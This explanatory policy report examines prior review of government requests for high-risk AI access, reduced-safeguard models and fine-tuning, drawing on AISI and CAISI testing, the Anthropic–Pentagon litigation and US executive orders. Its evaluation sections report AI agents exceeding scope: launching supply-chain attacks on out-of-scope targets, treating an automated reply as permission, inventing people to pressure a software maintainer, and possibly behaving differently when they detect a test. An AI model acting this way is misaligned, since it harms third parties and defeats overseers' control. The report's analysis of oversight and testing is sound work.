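# Prior Review of Government Access to High-Risk AI Capabilities and Fine-Tuning

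## What governments ask for, and what prior review would decide

Governments buy AI models from the same few companies as everyone else, but some of their agencies ask for more than the public gets: a model before its release, a version with weaker safeguards, or one retrained for military, intelligence or police work. In prior review, someone other than the government body making the request (the requesting agency) decides on it before access begins. The reviewer may be a court, commissioner, committee or other body, and can approve the request, refuse it or attach conditions.

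The question of prior review matters most for high-risk capabilities, which could cause grave harm or help the user abuse state power. Examples include offensive cyber work and mass analysis of personal data. A ministry does not need a judge's permission to get help with its letters, but a police force might need it to search ten years of phone records for likely protesters.

### How much control passes to the agency

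Requests differ in how much control moves from the supplier to the agency. The table runs from least to most.

| Kind of access | What the agency gets | What the supplier keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product | The released model with its usual refusals, filters and monitoring | Nearly everything, including the power to close the account |
| Early access | A model before its public release | Hosting, monitoring and usually the safeguards |
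| Reduced-safeguard model | A version with some or all refusals, filters or monitors weakened or off | Hosting, and whatever safeguards remain |
| Fine-tuning by the supplier | A model that the supplier trains further for the agency's purpose | The training process, and a chance to test the result |
| Fine-tuning by the agency | A model that the agency trains further on data it chooses | Possibly hosting, but perhaps no sight of secret data |
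| Possession of the weights | The model itself, as a file on the agency's own machines | The promises in the contract |

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Anyone who has them can run, copy or retrain the model where the supplier can't monitor it, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

Ranking requests by how much control the agency takes is a poor guide to their danger. An agency that fine-tunes a small model to translate documents takes more control than one that uses a frontier hacking model with its filters off, but the hacking model needs closer review. Agencies can also get some models without asking a supplier, because some developers publish their weights. In mid-2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier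 models released four to seven months earlier, so an agency that a supplier turns down can download a model that is not far behind. To cover that case, a rule would have to bind the agency and not only its suppliers.

Privileged government access has already benefited the public. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later tested the released version. Its team found two security flaws and combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. However, an unreleased model may not yet have the controls its own maker thinks it needs. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused internal work with GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased,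 wherever that work did not meet new, stricter security requirements.

### A reduced-safeguard model in government hands

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested the model with reduced safeguards. The test ran in a simulation, with the cyber classifiers (filters designed to block attack activity) turned off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others then install, against targets outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

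When AISI tried new instructions that limited Astra to a list of local systems, it still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. Astra also often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. These details matter more for a reviewer than the headline rate, because they show that a written limit did not reliably hold and that a permission step with no human behind it provided very little protection.

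AISI named the test's main weakness, which is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. In September 2026, OpenAI also reported a contrary result from its own alignment evaluations, in which Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, since the tests and the safeguards in place differ. But a reviewer who received only OpenAI's results would form a rather different view of the model from one who received only AISI's.

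AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an earlier test that did reach real people. In July, AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times on seven models, with access to the open internet and the developers' cyber filters disabled. AISI could disable the filters because it was a "trusted testing partner", and the configurations it used are not commercially available. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

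AISI is a careful government body with a defensive purpose. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and by its own account it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities grew. The task prompt named some systems as out of scope, as OpenAI noted in its account of the incident, but nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. AISI now requires teams to actively justify internet access. If there had been a reviewer, they could have imposed that condition beforehand and set a date to revisit it.

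The reviewer therefore has to check more than the agency's motives, because even an honest agency's model could take unauthorised action. OpenAI lists both malicious use and unauthorised action by the model as routes to severe cyber harm from Astra.

### Why fine-tuning needs its own decision

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen data or rewards, which alters its weights and changes its skills or behaviour. The result is a different model, so the original's test results and approval cannot cover it. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards. In October 2026, AISI reported that one safeguard for open-weight protein models was effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

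Timing is also a problem. Before the training run, the tuned model does not exist, so a reviewer can judge only the purpose, the data and the plan. Afterwards the model can be tested, but the agency has already spent its money and has a finished tool ready to use. The obvious answer is to decide twice, once before the training and once before anyone uses the result. The request file, which contains what the agency should give the reviewer at each point, needs its own worked example.

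### What an approval covers

A reviewer can approve a model, a use or a user, and approving one does not approve the others. Suppose an agency wants a model with reduced safeguards to look for weaknesses in government networks. Approving the model would set which version the agency gets and which safeguards remain. Approving the use would allow the search only on those networks. Approving the user would specify the team, and perhaps require that two of its members be present. If the reviewer approves only the model, the same team could also use it against a newspaper's servers.

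Approval of a model also becomes outdated quickly. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports a further AISI test that already includes Astra's successor. A model can also gain capabilities without any change to its weights. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, count components such as retrieval databases and prompts as part of an AI system, along with its weights and architecture, because those components strongly influence what the system can do. An agency that connects an approved model to a database of travel records has therefore built a system that the reviewer did not assess.

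Reviewing every use separately would be slow. The alternative is programme approval, in which the reviewer approves rules for a whole class of uses. This saves time, but it leaves the agency to judge whether each case falls within the class.

That is one reason to pair prior review with audit, in which inspectors check, after approval, what the agency did with its access and whether it stayed within the terms. Auditors have evidence of what prior reviewers could only forecast. But an audit cannot undo a leak of the weights or erase what an agency has learned about someone. Prior review can prevent those harms if the reviewer foresees them.

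### Two directions of review

Governments also review AI companies, for example by vetting public releases, but these reviews are a check on the company, not on the government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes several such powers. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models under published articles of the AI Act. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary previews of certain models by the US government before any other partner sees them, and the threshold for which models count is classified. That same month, the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company cut off all its customers to comply.

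None of those powers decides whether an agency may use a model for surveillance or attack. But a preview meant for safety testing also gives the government a model that almost nobody else has. RUSI calls government access "neither novel nor necessarily illegitimate" but objects to criteria that outsiders cannot see. The objection is fair and also applies to the government's own requests. A reviewer with access to secret information could partly address it by applying criteria that the public cannot read, but the public would then have to trust the reviewer.

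### The argument from concentrated power

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, makes the fullest argument for having several parties control this kind of access in its April 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. The report concerns systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as cyber offence, weapons development and political strategy.

1. Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse an order they think illegal or wrong, and that reluctance has been a crucial check on power.
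2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of those people, so a leader would no longer need their cooperation.
3. The replacements may simply obey. Leaders have both a motive and the formal authority to demand obedient systems, it is hard to specify when a machine should refuse, and a crisis reduces scrutiny.
4. Separately, the strongest capabilities may end up with very few people. Only a handful of companies can afford frontier models, they will not release the most dangerous abilities, and heads of state or military leaders can claim access on national security grounds.
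5. If many actors held such capabilities, they could keep one another in check. A small group that holds them alone could hack military systems, plan around legal limits or sway elections, even if the army has not automated anything.
6. No single person or small group should therefore control access.

The report also warns of secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to secretly serve a particular person or group. Forethought thinks company executives are the most likely to do this, but says an official could too.

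A reviewer today has the most reason to accept the premise about human refusal, which already applies to small cases. An analyst might refuse to search for a minister's critics, but a tool that runs whatever query it gets would not. The premise about capability has gained some support in one field. In the AISI test that Mathur describes, GPT-6 Astra got through a simulated company network in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. However, a setup error had started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, and a small company's network is very different from an army's. The premise about obedience is the hardest to reconcile with recent tests, because Forethought fears machines that follow orders too well, whereas AISI's agents went beyond their orders. A request to make a model more compliant might seem to fix the second problem but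 could cause the first.

Forethought proposes two remedies that bear on prior review. The first is multi-party permission, so that no one person can open a model without guardrails. Access would need approval from several people or would run through an interface that logs and monitors use, and projects using a lot of computing power would need more approvals. The second is shared access, which would give dangerous capabilities to several trusted parties, such as auditors, AI safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature. Where sharing a capability is too risky, those parties would at least see the logs. For military capabilities, Forethought prefers oversight by several government bodies to wide sharing.

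Third, Forethought wants contracts that give both the company and the government a veto over particularly dangerous projects or deployments. Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fought over this kind of term. Forethought also raises the possibility of a court veto over unlawful orders to autonomous weapons.

These are building blocks, and Forethought says it has significant uncertainty about which specific rules would work best. Requiring permission from several parties is a much weaker check if they all answer to the same minister. Sharing a dangerous capability carries a different risk, because each additional holder could leak it.

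### The case for letting governments decide

The first argument against prior review is that it would undermine the authority of elected governments. Voters choose a government, the law puts it in charge of defence and policing, and ministers answer for what they do. On this view, a company executive or unelected commissioner who blocks a lawful programme replaces a democratic judgement with a private or judicial one. Forethought itself concedes that institutional leaders have legitimate authority, and gives this as one reason it is hard to say when an AI system should disobey them.

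Delay can also weaken security. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that, in late 2025, used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. The group did not have to wait for a commissioner's approval. If a defender spends six weeks applying for a model that would have found a vulnerability, attackers have that time to exploit it. Forethought's own plan would give cyber capabilities to those who secure critical systems before releasing them more widely. Forethought also warns that a power-seeking leader can more easily remove rules that reduce productivity too much.

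The argument from authority is strong against making a supplier the sole judge, but much weaker against a reviewer created by statute, whose power comes from the same legislature as the agency's. It also doesn't justify letting the official who wants the capability decide whether the law allows it. The argument from delay deserves more weight than advocates of review tend to give it. It supports programme approval for routine defensive work and a fast track for emergencies, with a short time limit and a full decision afterwards. It is a weak objection to reviewing non-urgent requests, and a plan to fine-tune a model on years of stored records will rarely be urgent.

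No state appears to have a body dedicated to deciding government requests for high-risk AI capabilities or fine-tuning, though a secret one could exist. RUSI describes the standards for access to frontier models as fragmented, with AI companies setting them ad hoc for different parties. When a model's weights are not public, the supplier is therefore the first party able to refuse a request.

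## Anthropic and the Pentagon: the supplier's contract as a check

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of Defense use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The government responded by trying to shut the company out of all federal work, and Anthropic sued. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department now calls itself the Department of War, and the court papers use that name.

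### Exceptions for a government customer

A supplier acts as reviewer mainly through its usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with a model. It can relax that policy for a customer it trusts. Anthropic adopted a policy on exceptions for governments in 2024, the year US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. According to the District Court, Claude Gov's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations by January 2026. Offensive cyber work is a high-risk capability, so Anthropic had already approved at least one high-risk use. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare stayed in place throughout.

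The Pentagon didn't treat those bans as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

Exceptions can also correct a supplier's mistakes. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and its own partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. The outcome was sensible, but the supplier and the agency didn't need anyone else's agreement to reach it.

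### From negotiation to blacklisting

The Pentagon began to insist on "all lawful uses" in September 2025, according to a later Anthropic petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The demand came with a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the new clause would also have covered contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

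Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. He argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

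At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

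On 26 February Anthropic published its refusal. It accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said its contracts had never included the two disputed uses. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred anyone who does business with the US military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

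The formal designation is dated 3 March and is based on two statutes. On 4 March, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the government's measures while the case continued but left the department free to switch suppliers. She wrote that if the worry was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026).

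Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, and Anthropic won on most of its claims. She held that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation broke the first of the two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. In her view, openly holding firm on contract terms did not fit that description. She rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

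Before a designation, the statute requires the secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell congressional committees which ones he considered. Department rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The District Court found no sign that Hegseth had considered any alternatives. The four-page risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, and was dated the Monday after Hegseth's Friday announcement. Any scheme of prior review could fail in the same way if it lets an official with a stake in the outcome write the assessment.

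Anthropic had to challenge the designation under the second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, in a different court, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. In April that court declined to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

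ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the main passages of the ruling. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but read the law as depending "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

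The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest. Lin applied a statute about sabotage by adversaries. The D.C. Circuit majority interpreted different wording, including "otherwise manipulate", which it took to mean "arrange, operate, or control", and said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in department work, while the rest of the federal government may still buy from Anthropic.

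Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The two sides do not appear to have settled.

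### What Anthropic could see and stop

The litigation also produced an unusually detailed account of how little control a supplier can have once a government is using its model. The table lists ways a supplier might control that use and, based on the evidence before the District Court, what control Anthropic had at the Pentagon.

| Means of control | How it could limit an agency | What Anthropic had |
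|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The agency promises not to do certain things | Two bans that it could not enforce technically |
| Training | The model itself declines some tasks | Some influence before delivery, none afterwards |
| Monitoring | The supplier detects misuse and may block it | A monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't intervene |
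| Hosting | The supplier can cut off access | No power to reach, alter or shut down a delivered model |
| Further training | The supplier can refuse to make the version the agency wants | It trains each new version, but the department tests it and decides whether to deploy it |

Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government later dropped that claim, and Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an analyst had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had no direct way to know. Even a supplier that hosts its model has nothing to inspect later under zero-retention terms, because it keeps no record of prompts and answers.

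A supplier may learn second-hand how its model is being used. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another software vendor, had questioned a use of Claude during a military operation. The record doesn't show what worried the executive. Michael named no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it. This is a very poor review procedure, because the company heard something about one operation and asked a vendor about it, and the department then cited the question as evidence that the company was a risk.

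The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic wanted to decide individual cases. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic denied in March 2026 that it had ever sought a role in operational decisions, and said its two bans concerned broad areas of use. Its head of policy, Sarah Heck, also said under oath that it had offered contract language disclaiming any veto over lawful operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any limit on operations beyond the usage policy. That finding favours the company, though nobody has published a transcript of the meeting. If Michael's account is right, Anthropic was proposing that the military phone a company for case-by-case approval during an emergency, which is about the worst form of prior review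 available.

Refusing to train is the strongest of these powers, and it matters most for fine-tuning. A company that alone holds a model's weights can decline to run the training job, and it doesn't need to watch anyone's prompts to enforce that refusal. The same is true of refusals it trains into a model before delivery. But the D.C. Circuit majority cited Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" as support for the department's fear. Under this ruling, a supplier that builds its limits into the model may count as a supply-chain risk. Unless the full court changes the result, a company that wants to stay in the Pentagon's supply chain therefore has a reason to prefer limits that exist only on paper, which it can't enforce.

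### A customer that can go elsewhere

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised the same concerns. Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department.

The District Court order mentions a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on. Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked internal message, for which Anthropic later apologised. His verdict is weak evidence because he was a competitor writing within hours of losing the customer. A contractual ban like Anthropic's covers any use that fits its wording, even one that no filter would recognise, but the supplier may never learn of a breach. A technical layer can block a request without anybody's cooperation, but only if it recognises the request and the department can't switch it off. A reviewer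 comparing the two would need to know who runs the layer, who can change it, and what happens when it blocks something the department considers lawful.

Hegseth's January rule makes that last question harder. If every contract must permit any lawful use, a layer that blocks a lawful request conflicts with the supplier's contract. OpenAI could keep its layer only if the department agreed to it or if it blocked only illegal requests.

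The measures also put financial pressure on Anthropic, which estimated that they would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic prepared these figures for a lawsuit, and the government replied that the company had kept growing. Lin gave that reply little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company in the meantime. The threatened loss was far larger than the $200 million agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the designation, and trade associations told the court that their members feared the same treatment.

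Anthropic refused to concede two points and accepted nearly everything else. A company with less money, or a less stubborn chief executive, might have conceded those two as well, and the public would probably never have heard about it. Competition weakens this kind of check even if most suppliers are careful, because the department needs only one that will agree.

### Whether a company should decide at all

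Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said the matter belonged to the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". In March, S&P Global reported the department's position that a private company could not dictate how tools are used in a national security emergency.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the argument more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that sells mission-critical AI and then "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will work, and Thayer thinks Lin gave too little weight to uncertainty about whether it will.

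The usual reply is that a firm may choose what it sells, so the "veto" was just a condition of sale that the buyer could reject. Anthropic never claimed the power to stop the Pentagon from conducting surveillance or building weapons. It declined to supply Claude for those purposes, said so before signing, and offered to help the department move to a competitor. The department was free to buy elsewhere, and Lin's orders never required it to keep using Claude.

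The reply is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic usurped a public power, but a weaker defence of suppliers as reviewers. If the government can buy from someone else whenever a company refuses, the refusal keeps the company's conscience clear but may not protect the people under surveillance. If the model is so far ahead of its rivals that the government can't replace it, the company holds something close to a veto, and Hegseth's complaint is stronger. The government also claimed it could use the Defense Production Act to compel supply, which would limit the right to decline. It never tried, so no court has ruled on whether that law could force a company to remove safeguards or retrain a model.

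Anthropic's limits also lack public authority. The company wrote them and can drop them, and a person affected by an exception has no right to be heard or to appeal. Cullen O'Keefe responded to the dispute by proposing congressional approval, which would at least give the decision to people voters can remove.

### What "any lawful use" leaves open

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If he was right about the law, Anthropic's surveillance ban would have prohibited nothing that a clause permitting any lawful use would have allowed. The dispute makes sense only if Anthropic's ban covered some lawful uses, or if the department objected to a supplier setting any limits at all.

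An agency may already hold lawfully obtained location records, travel bookings and purchase histories on millions of people. Reading them all once took more analysts than any agency could hire, so legislators had little reason to forbid it. A model could use these records to profile everyone in a city, including where each person sleeps, worships and spends the evening. If no statute addresses such profiling, an "any lawful use" clause permits it unless a court finds it unconstitutional. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, asked the D.C. Circuit to consider a brief on how much data the department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

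Requiring that uses be lawful also does little to ensure that the tool works. Part of Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude would make mistakes, and a weapon can comply with every statute and still select the wrong target. Parnell's assurance about human involvement doesn't remove that risk, because it described what the department wanted in February 2026, and a later secretary could want something else without having to amend the contract. The supplier's permission also widens automatically if Congress or a new legal opinion expands what counts as lawful.

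When the work is secret, the department's own lawyers will normally decide whether a use is lawful before the model is used. The people affected can't challenge a use they don't know about, and a supplier that has accepted the clause has given up its contractual ground for refusing.

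## United States: the executive approves its own access

In the United States, a federal agency that wants early access to a model needs the developer's consent and, at most, the approval of other executive branch officials. Two arrangements provide for early access: the testing agreements of CAISI (AISI's American counterpart) and an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. Neither requires approval from a judge or Congress. The Pentagon has a stricter procedure for autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to approve a system twice.

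### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This helps testers, who learn little about whether a model could write an exploit if it refuses to. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements also cover assessment after release, research, and testing in classified environments.

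Evaluators from across government may take part alongside CAISI's own staff, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. An intelligence officer could therefore spend a week testing an unreleased model with its filters off, then return to an office that would like to use it. The announcement mentions no rule against operational use and no limit on what visiting evaluators may take back, though the agreements themselves may contain both.

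NIST's listed aims also include a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities and of international competition in AI. This is a reasonable aim for a government, but it is broader than finding flaws for a company to fix, and it gives more agencies a reason to attend.

### What Executive Order 14409 allows

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the government published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026). It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, which would work in three steps:

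1. A developer asks whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, after consulting other executive officials.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
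3. The developer and the government together select those partners, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware. The table compares the final order with the CAISI agreements.

| Question | CAISI agreements, as announced | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives access? | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | "The Federal Government", with no agency named |
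| For what purpose? | Testing, research and informing the government | None stated for the 30-day access |
| Is testing kept apart from operational use? | No such rule announced | No such rule in the order |
| Is fine-tuning covered? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Who outside the executive must agree? | The developer | The developer |

The lack of a stated purpose could soon matter. If a tester used the model on the third day of early access to find an unknown flaw in a popular phone, a defensive agency would want the manufacturer to fix it, while an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. The order creates a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches, but it doesn't require testers to report to it what they find during the 30 days. The order also doesn't settle what happens to the government's access, or to what the government has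 learned, when the period ends.

The NSA's role makes the problem worse. Its director decides which models are dangerous enough to be covered, but the agency has an obvious use for those models because it collects foreign intelligence as well as defending military networks. Few other bodies could judge a hacking model as well, so choosing the NSA isn't foolish. But the order doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding whether the NSA may use a covered model.

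The order may set limits elsewhere, since it makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, nondisclosure and use. The requirements on use could strictly ban operations during testing or restrict almost nothing, because the order leaves the details to the framework.

Some of the access under the order is plainly meant for operational use. The order directs the Department of Homeland Security, through its cyber-defence agency CISA, to help agencies, state and local authorities and critical infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools. The tools include covered frontier models "where appropriate", and the operators include rural hospitals and community banks. This work is defensive, and there is a strong case for doing it quickly. Programme approval would suit it, with one set of conditions for all the hospitals,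 but the order doesn't provide for that either.

Three days later Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which matters more for military and intelligence work. It tells agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI. The Small Wars Journal (2026) includes customising models in its summary of the instruction to adapt AI, and fine-tuning is an obvious way to customise them. NSPM-11 therefore encourages agencies that want to retrain a model, and Executive Order 14409 contains no special approval step for doing so.

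The developer's consent is the only outside check on either route, and critics doubt that companies can freely withhold it. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank firmly opposes the administration but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Even a legitimate action could make a company hesitate to refuse the government a model.

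### A framework that only participants can read

An official told Axios that the White House had finished the framework by its deadline, and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three that had commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials went over the framework with industry on 4 August. The same day, three sources said that the White House did not plan to publish it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

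Officials have given two reasons for secrecy. The first is that national security tests could contain classified information. This deserves a serious answer, because an enemy who knew which tasks the NSA uses to measure hacking ability could learn what the agency worries about, and a developer could train a model to fail those tasks. The second expresses only a preference not to publish. A White House spokesperson said that officials need not share information with everyone merely because it is unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

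Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the departments of Commerce and the Treasury. Joe Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains the group's objection that the executive is choosing which companies can release models and which customers can have them, with no oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts. Allen also claims that the process has no legal authority. This claim is too strong for the access itself, since a government hardly needs a statute to accept a model that a company offers voluntarily, but it is stronger where officials hold back a release.

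The group wanted the unclassified material by 30 September, but the government refused in a letter of 30 October. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every one in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying index, which lists each record and the legal ground for withholding it.

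- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government claims exemptions for national security, for information protected by another statute, and for internal deliberations and legal advice.
- A draft executive order of 24 May, also seven pages, is the only record that the government cites on its legal authority. It withholds the draft as a confidential presidential and legal document.
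- The other 28 records are messages to AI labs about which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists.

By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds. The earliest message to a lab in the index dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing partners while they were still writing the rules. The framework's seven pages have to cover confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property, as well as any limits on the government's own use. That is enough space for a clear ban on operational use, but it leaves little room for a procedure to decide hard cases.

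Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, offers the best reply to the claim that secrecy is necessary. For decades, US export controls have used public thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor performance, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes that officials do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the steps by which the NSA director decides, while keeping the test tasks secret.

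The comparison is imperfect because an AI capability is harder to define than the length of an encryption key, which anyone can count in bits. A phrase like "able to automate an attack on a company network" is imprecise without a test, and a detailed definition could reveal part of that test. De Mooy considers using the computing power used in training as a public screen, since developers can measure it in advance. She also explains that it can't be the whole rule, because fine-tuning takes little computing power and can change what a model does. For the same reason, an agency could retrain a powerful model for its own purposes without crossing the threshold.

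Her argument is even stronger for rules on the government's own conduct, which she doesn't discuss at length. Publishing a rule such as "testers may not use the model in operations" wouldn't help an enemy pass or fail a benchmark. The public could also know which agencies may take part, who approves exceptions and how long logs are kept, without seeing any test tasks. The case for hiding the names of some trusted partners is better, because an attacker would like to know which companies hold an unreleased hacking model. That argument covers most of the government's 28 messages, but not the rules.

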